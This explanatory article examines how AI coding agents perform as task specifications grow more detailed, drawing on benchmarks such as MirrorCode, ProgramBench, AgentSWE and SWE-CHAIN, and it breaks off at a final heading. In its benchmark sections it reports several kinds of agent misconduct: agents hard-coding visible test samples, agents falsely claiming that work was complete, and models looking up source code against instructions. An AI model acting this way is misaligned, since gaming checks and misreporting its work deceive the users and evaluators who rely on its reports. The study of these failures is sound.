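# AI coding agents and precise specifications: who does the work, and how to compare human and AI programmers fairly

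## What do planning, specification and implementation mean in programming?

A programmer first has to establish what the program must do. This is the specification, which may consist of prose, examples, tests or formal logic. The programmer then plans how to meet it, and the plan covers the parts to build, their order and the main design decisions. Implementation turns the specification and plan into working code, and it includes debugging. One person often does all of this in an afternoon without noticing where one stage ends and the next begins. The boundaries matter more when programmers use coding agents, because they have to decide how much of the work to hand over. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done.

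Some users report that they can hand over nearly all the coding once the plan is precise. One described this in late December 2025, in a comment on the post *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* on the forum LessWrong. The commenter spent a few hours over several days writing design documents and general instructions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then let it work through very long to-do lists alone. The commenter estimated that Claude did "weeks of coding" in a few hours, and that the main delay was their own slowness in giving it more to do. They concluded that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was "clearly superhuman already" on pure coding tasks.

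This is one person's report, with no code to inspect, and "weeks" is a guess about how long the job would have taken by hand. Claude did some of the planning as well as the implementation, while the commenter mostly made choices and corrections. Claude proposed the design, the commenter said which parts to do differently, and Claude then wrote the to-do list and gave each item to a subagent (a separate run of the model with its own instructions).

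The commenter was questioning the "time horizon" reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes with a given reliability. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had appeared a month before the comment and had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes at 50% reliability. The commenter believed that METR gives a model an unfamiliar codebase and no design help, so that its tests measure architecture as well as coding. The two figures may not conflict, because a good to-do list cuts weeks of work into pieces that each take a person an hour or two, and a model with a five-hour horizon should manage most of those.

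Other programmers in the same thread disagreed. One wrote only about 1% of their lines by hand but still had to tell Claude which architecture and abstractions to use and stop it from taking shortcuts. For another, who was adding a feature that lets a client resume its session after losing its connection to a server, a correct and detailed plan was not enough. Claude could not find a working design, so the programmer supplied one. Claude correctly wrote the exact code changes into the plan but then left one out of the code. When tests exposed the gap, Claude added a different, cruder fix, and it made the planned change only after the programmer told it to re-read the plan.

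Both experiences date from the winter of 2025–26, when the tools were changing quickly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was still calling the models' output "slop" and preferred autocomplete for most of his own coding. In February 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By April METR had early results in which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

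### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent of it, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program, the harness, which can search files, edit them and run commands for the model. OpenAI's agent Codex is a typical case. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that its command-line version runs on the programmer's own machine. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) summarises the loop at its core. The harness passes the user's input to the model, which either replies to the user or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness also has to manage what that input includes, and an early instruction can drop out during a long job.

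Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and says these phases blend together. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a request for a like button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something it believes works, which the person then checks. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete or needs more information.

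That stopping rule ties the agent's work closely to the specification. If the programmer has supplied tests, the agent can run them and keep working until they pass, but if it has only a one-sentence request, it can check its work only against its own reading of that sentence.

### Planning decisions and execution decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and list the meaningful decisions in each. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. Execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write, in what language, and which commands to run. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

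For example, a rate limiter caps the number of requests each client can send to an online service, so that one careless script cannot overwhelm it. Deciding whether the cap applies to a user account or an internet address is part of planning, as is deciding what response a refused client gets. Deciding which file holds the new code is part of execution.

The line between planning and execution is not always so clear. Suppose the agent stores each client's remaining budget in the memory of the server process. If the service runs on four servers, each client has four budgets, and the limit is four times looser than anybody intended. Some decisions that look like execution details are planning decisions that nobody noticed, and anyone counting decisions will misclassify them.

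### A ladder of specification levels

The specification level of a task is how much detail its description gives the person or agent who must carry it out. The same rate limiter can be described at any of six levels.

The lowest level of specification is a one-line request, such as "Add rate limiting to the API." It leaves almost everything open, including how many requests to allow, what counts as a client and which method to use. The choice of method affects clients. If the limiter counts requests per calendar minute with a limit of 100, a client can send 100 in the last second of one minute and 100 in the first second of the next. A limiter that refills the allowance gradually would let through only a few more than 100 in those two seconds.

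An issue report, which users and colleagues file when something is wrong, adds a description of the problem and the change they want. It might read: "Last night one customer's script sent thousands of requests a minute and the service stopped responding. Cap each customer at about 100 a minute and tell them when they can try again." The solver now knows the purpose, the approximate limit and that a refusal must include a waiting time, but must still choose the method, the function names and how to treat unusual requests.

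The next level names the interfaces, meaning the functions that other code will call, with their inputs and outputs. UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of university course slides, contains an example of this kind. It describes a "token bucket". Each client has a bucket that starts full, every request costs some number of tokens, and elapsed time refills the bucket at a fixed rate up to its capacity. The limiter allows a request if the bucket holds enough tokens and subtracts the cost; otherwise it refuses and subtracts nothing. With a capacity of 5 and a refill of one token per second, a first request costing 3 leaves 2. Three seconds later the bucket is full again, and a request costing 2 leaves 3. The description also fixes the form of the call:

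`allow(key: Key, now: Seconds, cost: Tokens) -> Decision`

The returned `Decision` must indicate whether the limiter allowed the request, how long to wait before retrying and how many tokens remain.

This is less complete than it looks. The course's author gave it to six agents (two runs of Anthropic's Haiku, two of its Sonnet, one of its Opus and one of OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and ran the same 22 events through each result. All six programs allowed a request with a cost of zero. Five accepted a cost of minus one, and in four programs this pushed the balance above the bucket's capacity, so a client could raise its own balance by sending a negative cost. Five of the six also returned a finite waiting time for a request costing 10 tokens from a bucket that holds at most 5, although that request can never succeed. The obvious formula, missing tokens divided by refill rate, gives (10 − 5) / 1 = 5 seconds,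 so the client could keep waiting five seconds and failing forever.

Six runs of a classroom exercise cannot establish how often agents make such choices. They do show that agreement between agents is poor evidence that a description is complete, since different models can fill the same gap in the same way. The three cases also differ in kind. Letting a free request through is a defensible policy that the author of the slides did not want, but a negative cost that creates tokens is a defect under any policy.

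Specifying the full behaviour with edge cases closes these gaps. In the slides, this takes three rules. The system rejects any cost of zero or less before it reaches the limiter. A request that exceeds the bucket's capacity gets a refusal marked "never retry", and the scheduler, the component that queues retries, must not queue it. Two calls with the same timestamp take effect in the order they arrive. A person need not think of all these cases alone, because the recommended prompt has the agent list them with the consequences of each option. The prompt also tells the agent "Do not choose product policy", and the person then approves the choices that affect other code. This level still leaves open storage and the fit with the rest of the codebase. In the slides' example, the agent finds another component that relies on every refusal having a finite waiting time, and somebody has to decide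 which of the two to change.

A test suite turns such rules into checks that a computer can run. One test in the slides sends a request costing 6 to a limiter with a capacity of 5, then checks that the answer is "never retry" and that the scheduler's queue is empty. This test gives an agent a clear signal for when to stop and shows it the exact names that the tests use. But a test checks only single cases, while a written rule covers a whole range. Anything the tests leave out is still open, such as what happens when two requests from one client arrive at the same instant on different processors.

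Pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps in informal notation, leaves least to decide:

```
if cost <= 0: reject the request
balance = min(capacity, balance + rate × seconds since last request)
if cost > capacity: refuse, never retry
if cost <= balance: balance = balance − cost, allow
otherwise: refuse, retry after (cost − balance) / rate
```

At this point the description has become a plan rather than a specification. The remaining work is to translate it into a real programming language, handle storage, connect it to the surrounding code and fix any bugs that result.

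A prompt's length is a poor guide to its place on this ladder, because the codebase can supply the missing detail. In *Claude wrote me a 400 commit RSS reader app*, another LessWrong post about Opus 4.5, a programmer describes building a news-reading service with web and Android versions. Nearly every feature of the Android app came from a one-sentence request to implement it "like how it works in the web app". The web app was a working specification that already settled most of the edge cases, and the programmer had worked out much of its high-level design and data model.

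### How a benchmark turns an old change into a task

Many coding benchmarks reuse finished human work. Their builders search open-source projects for a suitable pull request (a change that a programmer submitted for review) that the maintainers merged. They reset the project to its state just before the change and write a task description, often by copying the issue report that prompted it. The agent receives the old code and the description and writes its own change, without seeing the human's change, which serves as the reference solution. The builders grade the agent's change with hidden tests, usually the ones that came with the original pull request plus older tests that should still pass.

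The original programmer wrote those tests with one solution in mind, so an agent's score depends partly on how fully the task is specified. Suppose the hidden tests for the issue report about the customer's script include the "never retry" check. An agent that answers an oversized request with an ordinary error message has done what the report asked, but it fails. Such a task is underspecified, because the grading depends on a requirement that can't be found in the description or the codebase. The builders can repair it by adding a hint taken from the reference solution or its tests. The hint raises the task's specification level, so a pass is then weaker evidence that the agent can work out what the program needed. Two agents with the same score on tasks at different levels have therefore shown different abilities.

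### Three senses of "most of the work"

The claim that an agent does most of the work can refer to the code, the decisions or the hours, and the agent's share of each can differ.

The share of code that an AI writes is the easiest contribution to count. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, reported 259 merged pull requests in thirty days, with 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed, and said that Claude had written every line (quoted in Willison, 2025). Cherny has an obvious interest in the product, and the LessWrong post cautions that many of these changes may have been a few lines each. Even if Claude did write all the code, a human could have chosen every one of the 259 changes.

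Share of decisions comes closer to what people usually mean by doing the work, but it depends on how the decisions are counted. If naming a file counts as much as choosing a token bucket, the agent's share will be large.

The share of code an agent writes can be much larger than the share of time it saves. In a hypothetical example, a feature takes ten hours by hand: two to plan, six to write and debug, and two to review. An agent now writes all the code, but the programmer spends three hours on a more careful specification and three on reading unfamiliar code. The agent has written 100% of the code and saved 40% of the time. Even if planning and review had stayed at two hours each, the saving would have been only 60%, because implementation took six of the original ten hours.

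In May 2026, METR described another problem with measuring in hours. People change what they do once they have AI, so the gain on their old tasks, the gain on their new tasks and the gain in the value of their work can diverge substantially. Programmers with agents build things they would not otherwise have built. The LessWrong commenter's "weeks of coding" in a few hours saved weeks only if the commenter would otherwise have spent them writing the same code by hand.

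## Can an agent build a whole program from a complete specification?

Some programmers say that an agent does nearly everything once the plan is precise. One way to test this is to give an agent a specification with no gaps and see what it builds. Written descriptions nearly always have gaps, as the rate limiter's did, but a working copy of the program has none, because anyone can run it to see how it handles an odd input.

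### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, worked with METR to turn this idea into a benchmark called *MirrorCode*, released in June 2026. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. All 25 target programs run from the command line, and they include Unix utilities, data query tools, cryptography and compression software, and interpreters (programs that run code written in some programming language).

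Epoch AI describes the procedure on the benchmark's leaderboard page. The agent gets a copy of the original program that it can run on any input, any number of times, but can't read. It also gets the documentation, a set of example tests, and a tool that runs those tests on its unfinished code. It has no internet connection, so it can't look up the source code or download other people's libraries. The evaluators then copy the agent's program to a separate environment without the original, so a program that secretly called the original would fail. Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the agent never sees 34% of them, which guards against a program that merely stores the answers to the visible ones. The agent solves the task only if its program passes every test, and the output must match the original's exactly.

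If the agents in the classroom exercise had been able to query a running limiter, they could have sent it a request with a cost of minus one and copied its behavior. They would also have copied its mistakes, since in MirrorCode the original program's behavior is correct by definition.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a Go toolkit for handling evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one edge case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Under the benchmark's rule, gotree remains unsolved, though Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect.

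Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. At 40 hours a week that is 80 to 680 hours, which would make the agent about 6 to 49 times as fast. The range appears to rest on judgement. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, called its human times guesses in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast recorded before the release, and said "We don't have data on this." For another task with a 16,000-line original, he described his own estimate of several weeks as "extremely speculative". Even two weeks would be much longer than the agent's 14 hours, but an estimate with an eightfold spread can't replace a human baseline, which would require people to attempt the task under the same rules.

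Opus 4.7 solved 56% of all the benchmark's tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Runs that failed typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI thinks the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30% of the tasks, mostly simple programs such as a calendar utility.

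Counting solved programs gives a more favorable result than the solve rate, because a program counts as solved if any model has one perfect run on it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper as reporting that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. Gotree must be among those four. The agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code, and did badly on a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

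The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but according to the paper, as quoted by Clark, Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. Both accounts are probably right. The paper also counts gotree as a success, although that rebuild fell just short of a perfect score, and the same may be true of pkl.

These attempts were long, and some were expensive. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's current leaderboard drops the small programs and tests the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes) and seven days, so the leaderboard's scores aren't comparable with the 56%. It also includes newer models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

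### The same job with fewer checks

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set agents almost the same task a month before MirrorCode came out and got nearly the opposite result. None of the nine models it tested fully rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 was tested on both benchmarks, which makes a comparison possible.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
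| Material for the agent | original to run, documentation, example tests | original to run, documentation |
| Tests visible during the build | about two thirds | none |
| Limit on one attempt | 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Spending by Opus 4.7 | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per task on average |
| Tasks that Opus 4.7 solved | 56% | 0% |

Program size doesn't explain the difference. ProgramBench includes large programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, but its median program has about 8,600 lines, roughly half as many as gotree. Hidden requirements don't explain it either. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the program's documentation. The agent could have discovered every tested behavior by running the original program.

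The agents seem to have stopped early. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 16, far below the limit of 1,000 steps, so in most runs they presumably judged the work finished. In MirrorCode, an agent that believes it is done can run the visible tests and see which ones fail. In ProgramBench, it has to think of the checks itself, running the original program on various inputs and comparing the results. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer questioning a product manager, where the answers are all available but the developer has to think of the questions.

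No one can attribute the whole gap to the visible tests, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways that matter, including budget and choice of programs. In both cases, the agent could have found out everything about the required behaviour, but this was clearly not enough for it to build the program.

### Recall, structure and the missing original

All these programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training and may be partly remembering it. Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed on programs where the screen found evidence of recall, the opposite of what we would expect if memory explained the successes. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it can't rule out that memorisation contributed.

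Differences in difficulty could confound this comparison, because models are most likely to have memorized famous programs, which may also be larger.

Yang and colleagues also checked for recall by requiring the agents to write in a different language from the original program's. An agent that was reciting code should then do worse. Opus 4.7 and its predecessor did, but the three GPT models improved slightly and the rest hardly changed. The rule pushed many agents towards Python, which they seem to handle well, and this may be one reason the others didn't do worse. So there is some sign of recall in Opus 4.7, the model that did best on both benchmarks. But it also rebuilt gotree in several languages, which takes more than reciting Go.

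Cutting off the internet was necessary. When Yang and colleagues restored access for four models and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on about half the tasks, so the true rate is uncertain.

A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter also objected that many of the target programs are collections of separate functions with little architecture to design. A toolkit with 40 commands, for example, can be split into 40 modest jobs. Epoch AI replies in effect that the agent must still devise a structure for the whole program, since it has no source code to translate piece by piece. Neither benchmark settles this, because neither grades structure. Yang and colleagues examined the code and found that the models favoured a few large files with long functions, quite unlike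 the human-written code. A program like that can pass every test and still be very hard to change later.

People also rarely need an exact copy of a program that already exists. The need arises when a company moves an old system to a new language, or when somebody wants a second version for another platform, as when the programmer asked for an Android app that worked like the web app. Most new software has no original to query, so somebody has to decide on the behaviour and write it down, and that work could use up much of the effort the agent saves.

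### Standards and compilers

For a new program, the closest thing to an original is usually a published standard. CommonMark, for example, defines exactly how to convert Markdown, a simple formatting notation, into a web page. It was also a MirrorCode target, and before the release Adamczewski named it as the hardest target that agents could definitely complete.

Anthropic's C compiler was a larger project. Early in 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude build it with about $20,000 of computing. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and C has a detailed standard and several mature compilers to compare against. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini stopped more or less on instinct, when progress seemed to stall and Claude's attempts at optimisation were introducing bugs. Adamczewski was unsure whether more money would have produced a compiler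 as efficient as GCC, the established open-source one.

Those bugs came from work on speed, which a definition of correct behaviour usually leaves out. The C standard defines what a compiled program must do, and a compiler whose programs run ten times too slowly can still satisfy it. MirrorCode's tests also ignore speed, because they compare only the text that a program prints. A specification can cover output completely and still omit qualities that users would notice within a day.

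### When the specification is a formal statement

A programmer can also write a requirement as a statement in formal logic and have a computer check a proof that the code satisfies it. Unlike tests, which try particular inputs, a proof covers every input the statement applies to. For the rate limiter, one such statement would be that no sequence of requests, whatever their costs, can raise a client's balance above the bucket's capacity. Four of the six classroom programs could never have been proved to satisfy it, because a request with a negative cost breaks the rule in those programs. The checker either accepts or rejects a proof, so an agent working on one has an unusually clear signal for when to stop.

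Until recently this was too laborious for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in work done with a partner, Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

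In these projects Claude was proving properties of existing code, not building a program from a formal specification. The properties are also narrow. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is valuable because attackers exploit memory errors, but a program that always returned the wrong answer could have this property too. Somebody still has to choose which properties to state, and the checker can't tell whether they chose the right ones.

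### Requirements in prose, graded on unseen cases

Customers who commission software usually supply a document and a couple of examples. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built the 25 tasks in *AgentSWE* to resemble such a commission. The coding agent must deliver another AI agent that does one recurring job, such as translating scientific PDFs. In ten "creation" tasks, it starts from an empty folder. In ten "editing" tasks, it adds a capability to an existing product without breaking what already works. In the other five, it must raise a working agent's score on an established benchmark.

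For each creation or editing task, the coding agent gets two sample cases and a requirement document that covers the goal, how to launch the program, the files the program must produce, the restrictions, and the available resources. As it works, the agent can submit versions and receive scores and feedback on the two sample cases. The evaluators then freeze the program and run it on six cases the agent has not seen, which test requirements that the document states but the samples don't cover.

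A run scores zero if the program fails to launch, takes too long or produces nothing readable. Otherwise an AI judge gives partial credit from 0 to 100, using weighted criteria drawn from the requirement. The task score is the average over the six cases. A mean of 19.1 is therefore the average partial credit over the ten creation tasks, not the percentage of programs that worked.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average on creation, 19.1, but scored below 20 on eight of the ten tasks. Six of its scores were between 14 and 19, and a 60 for building an agent that repairs bugs made up almost a third of its total. Over all 50 creation runs by five models, the median score was 3.4 and 20 runs scored zero. Scores were higher on editing, where GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tied at 31.6, perhaps because an existing product already supplies most of a working program.

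The requirement stated what the unseen cases tested, so the failures did not come from missing information. Many agents fit their programs to the two samples rather than to the requirement. Eleven creation runs ended development with a score of at least 90 on the visible cases, and their programs averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. One of these programs had hard-coded the two samples. Hard-coding is much less useful in MirrorCode, which has hundreds of visible tests and lets the agent query the original program about anything they omit. Clear feedback didn't always help. In eight of ten editing runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the final version still violated a requirement that the feedback had identified.

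Other programs looked finished but failed when run. Wang and colleagues traced 270 creation runs on unseen cases, and 157 failed the basic validity checks, nearly always because the program crashed or timed out. An AI review of the source code could not distinguish these programs from the rest. Programs that scored zero averaged 44.2 for code quality, and the others averaged 45.8.

Wang and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time on two creation tasks, with three builds for each condition. Providing two sample cases instead of none raised the average score by about 30 points. Adding two more made no difference on one task and lowered the score on the other. Prescribing a design, with the components and their connections, made no difference to the PDF translator and cut the score for a slide-making agent from 29.6 to 7.4. Telling the agent to write extra cases and run its program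 from end to end may have helped a little. These are small experiments, and results varied widely between identical attempts. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol built the same editing task three times and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The prescribed design may also have been a poor one. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that a plan is the main thing an agent lacks.

There are several reasons to discount the low scores somewhat. The programs in these tasks depend on a language model, so they behave differently from one run to the next and are harder to get right than a tool that converts files. Wang and colleagues also deliberately extended the requirements beyond what the source projects did. No human programmer attempted the tasks, so nobody knows what a person would score with the same document and two examples. The main comparison covered five models, none of them a Claude model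 or GPT-6.

The agents' own reports are of limited help to a customer. In 9 of 61 final reports on the creation and optimisation tasks, the agent claimed that work was complete when its own records contradicted the claim. None of the reports of partial failure turned out to be wrong.

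## How does an agent's success change as the specification gets more detailed?

The agents in AgentSWE had a full requirement document and still failed most of the unseen cases, while the agents in MirrorCode could query the original program and rebuilt large pieces of software. Those benchmarks use different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of detail. In cleaner experiments, several research groups kept the task and the grading fixed and changed only the instructions.

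### Five descriptions of the same upgrade

Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and elsewhere built *SWE-CHAIN* (2026) to test whether agents can maintain a real Python package through a series of releases. The agent starts from an old version, gets a description of what the next release must do, and changes the code. It then begins the following upgrade from its own code, including any mistakes. For one package, the testing tool pytest, the researchers sent two agents through the same 12 upgrades, starting at version 8.0, with five levels of description:

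1. The project's release notes, with the linked issue reports and pull requests.
2. A statement of each problem and nothing else.
3. The problem statements, plus expectations and constraints in general terms.
4. The problem statements, plus expectations and constraints that name concrete functions and behaviours.
5. Everything in level 4, plus a list of behaviours and acceptance criteria.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions for levels 2 to 5 from the release notes and the real code changes. In the results below, "resolved" is the share of tests for new behaviour that pass after the agent's change. Precision is the number of resolved tests divided by the sum of resolved tests and older tests that the agent broke. F1 is the harmonic mean of the resolved share and precision.

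| Level | Opus 4.7 resolved | Opus 4.7 precision | Opus 4.7 F1 | GPT-5.5 resolved | GPT-5.5 precision | GPT-5.5 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5% | 8.9% | 14.8% | 47.4% | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 62.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 44.5% | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 88.1% | 75.5% | 53.4% | 92.1% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 89.2% | 76.3% | 68.1% | 93.3% | 78.7% |
| 5 | 73.9% | 93.5% | 82.5% | 67.8% | 89.7% | 77.3% |

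By far the largest gain came between levels 2 and 3, and nearly all of it was in precision. The share of new tests that Claude Opus 4.7 resolved rose by only 3.5 points, but its precision rose from 7.8% to 88.1%. At level 2, the agent broke about twelve working tests for every new one it passed, compared with about one for every seven at level 3.

The researchers' explanation is that expectations and constraints state how far a change should go and what behaviour it must preserve. A problem statement already describes what to change, and the agent can often work out the new behaviour from that. It is much less likely to guess what other code depends on. In the rate limiter example, an agent that knew only that oversized requests retry forever would sensibly return "never retry" and break the scheduler, which relies on a finite waiting time. One sentence about the scheduler would prevent this,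 though it wouldn't help the agent pass any more of the new tests.

These results come from one package and two models. Many tests in a package share core code, so one bad change can make many of them fail at once, and a few bad upgrades may account for much of the low precision. Still, both agents show the same jump. The raw issue reports and pull requests at level 1 contained more material than the bare problem statements but did no better on precision, which suggests that the amount of text mattered little.

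The gains after level 3 were smaller and less regular. GPT-5.5's resolve rate rose by almost 15 points at level 4 but did not rise further at level 5, where its precision fell. Opus 4.7 gained mainly at level 5. The researchers consider levels 4 and 5 close to giving away the answer, and they use level 3 for the main benchmark. At level 3, across all 12 chains of upgrades, Opus 4.7 resolved 60.8% of the new tests and the weakest model, MiniMax M2.7, resolved 20.2%.

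### Where the fault is, and what is wrong

A description can tell an agent where to work or what the result should be, and these two kinds of information differ greatly in value. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole codebases with many known bugs but told them nothing about the bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the seven models, fixed 4.7% of the 4,068 bugs.

They then added information for 684 of the bugs, across 20 codebases. Given the names of the files that the real fixes changed, Sol fixed 11.0%. Exact line ranges raised this to 19.2%, and the text of the original issue reports raised it to 75.3%.

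Part of that last jump comes from the scoring. Only bugs that the projects later fixed count, so an agent given no information may fix other real bugs and get no credit. An agent can also learn from the issue reports which bugs count. But it could learn that from the line ranges too, and they helped much less.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI instead removed information from complete task descriptions. A language model split each description into small pieces and labelled each piece as goal (what to produce), constraint (rules and thresholds), input (which file or data source) or context. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces and ran agents on the shortened version several times. If every attempt failed, they classed the missing piece as critical. If every attempt succeeded, the agents could evidently infer it.

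Pu and colleagues took their coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs and features in real projects. They kept only tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could all solve from the full description, and made 100 shortened versions of 75 of them. Four models had three attempts at each task, and one success counted as solving it. Their average solve rate fell from 91% with the full descriptions to 73% with the shortened ones. The size of that drop depends partly on the mix of versions the researchers chose, of which 31 had critical gaps, 35 had harmless ones and 34 fell in between.

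The four models solved fewer tasks when goal information was missing (57% to 64%) than when input information was missing (78% to 91%). An agent can search a codebase for the right file, but what the user wants may not be written there.

Describing a detail vaguely can hurt an agent's success more than leaving it out. On 233 shortened office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% when the researchers deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour code. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague references lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a missing detail is easier to recognise.

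### Bug reports written for people

These researchers edited or withheld information on purpose. Khatib, Mathews and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, instead studied the variation that already exists in real reports. They related 27 features of 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of GitHub issues that human annotators had checked for completeness, to the results of 87 repair agents.

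A blog post with the same main title, *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (2026), lists the effect sizes as odds ratios. Reports that suggest a fix had an odds ratio of 3.61, which means that a bug with an even chance of repair would have a 78% chance with the suggestion. The ratio was 2.82 for reports containing source code from the project, 2.52 for a script that reproduces the bug, and 2.33 for naming the files. Report length had a ratio of 0.49 per standard deviation, so one standard deviation of extra length would cut an even chance to 33%.

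These associations may not be causal, because a reporter who can suggest a fix has probably met an easier bug, and a long report may describe a messy one. The blog post misreads the statistics when it concludes that report quality matters three times as much as the choice of agent. The larger number measures how much the bugs differ in difficulty after the analysis has accounted for the reports' features.

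Khatib and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They altered 283 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro in 17 ways and gave them to two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 31B. Removing the stated requirements lowered the solve rate by 64.6 points for Qwen and 55.4 for Gemma. Removing references to files lowered it by 39.5 and 28.6 points. Even removing section headers, which left all the content in place, lowered it by 30.4 points for Qwen and 9.6 for Gemma.

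The blog post shows these drops from a baseline of 100%, which suggests that the comparison included only tasks the model had already solved at least once in three runs. If so, the model would have failed some of them on a second try even with the original report, and the smaller effects may be mostly chance. The order of the effects should be more reliable. Requirements mattered most, as in the experiments on *SWE-CHAIN* and LHAW.

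Human readers have long valued careful written instructions for triggering a bug. Khatib and colleagues found that such instructions helped agents little, but a script the agents could run was associated with more repairs.

The two models in the controlled experiment failed differently when information was missing. Qwen searched more widely and sometimes used all 50 of its turns without producing a change, while Gemma settled early on a plausible interpretation and implemented it. A reviewer would notice Qwen's failure at once, but Gemma's would look like a finished repair.

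### Do agents notice a gap and ask?

A person with an unclear assignment can ask questions, and an agent that did this well would need a less detailed specification at the start. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models from 2024 and 2025 on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each issue to a summary that left out most of the detail. The agent then worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the full issue and answered questions.

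When given only the summary, the agents by default made assumptions and went ahead without asking questions, so the researchers had to require questions to measure how much the answers helped. They also tested whether the models could tell complete issues from shortened ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4, at 89% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, at 84%, did this well.

When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its solve rate on full issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages are relative to the solve rate with the full issue, not the share of the loss that the answers recovered. The best improvement over the summary alone was 74%. The simulated user could also reveal which files needed changing, which a real reporter often doesn't know, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

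Newer models differ widely in how often they ask questions. When Pu and colleagues let agents question a simulated user, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts on the shortened SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and its solve rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and its solve rate did not improve, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Averaged over the four models, the answers brought the solve rate from 73% back up to 79%.

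Questions interrupt the user, and agents sometimes ask too many. In 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something, an AI judge found that it had asked for more clarification than it needed. Agents can partly adjust how much they ask to suit the user. On a set of tool-use tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described an attentive supervisor, and the answers raised its average progress by 25.6 points. When the instructions described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and the answers raised its average progress by 16.7 points. Writing five lines of specification at the start may take the user less time than answering several questions, but these experiments did not measure anyone's time.

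### Acting on an unclear instruction

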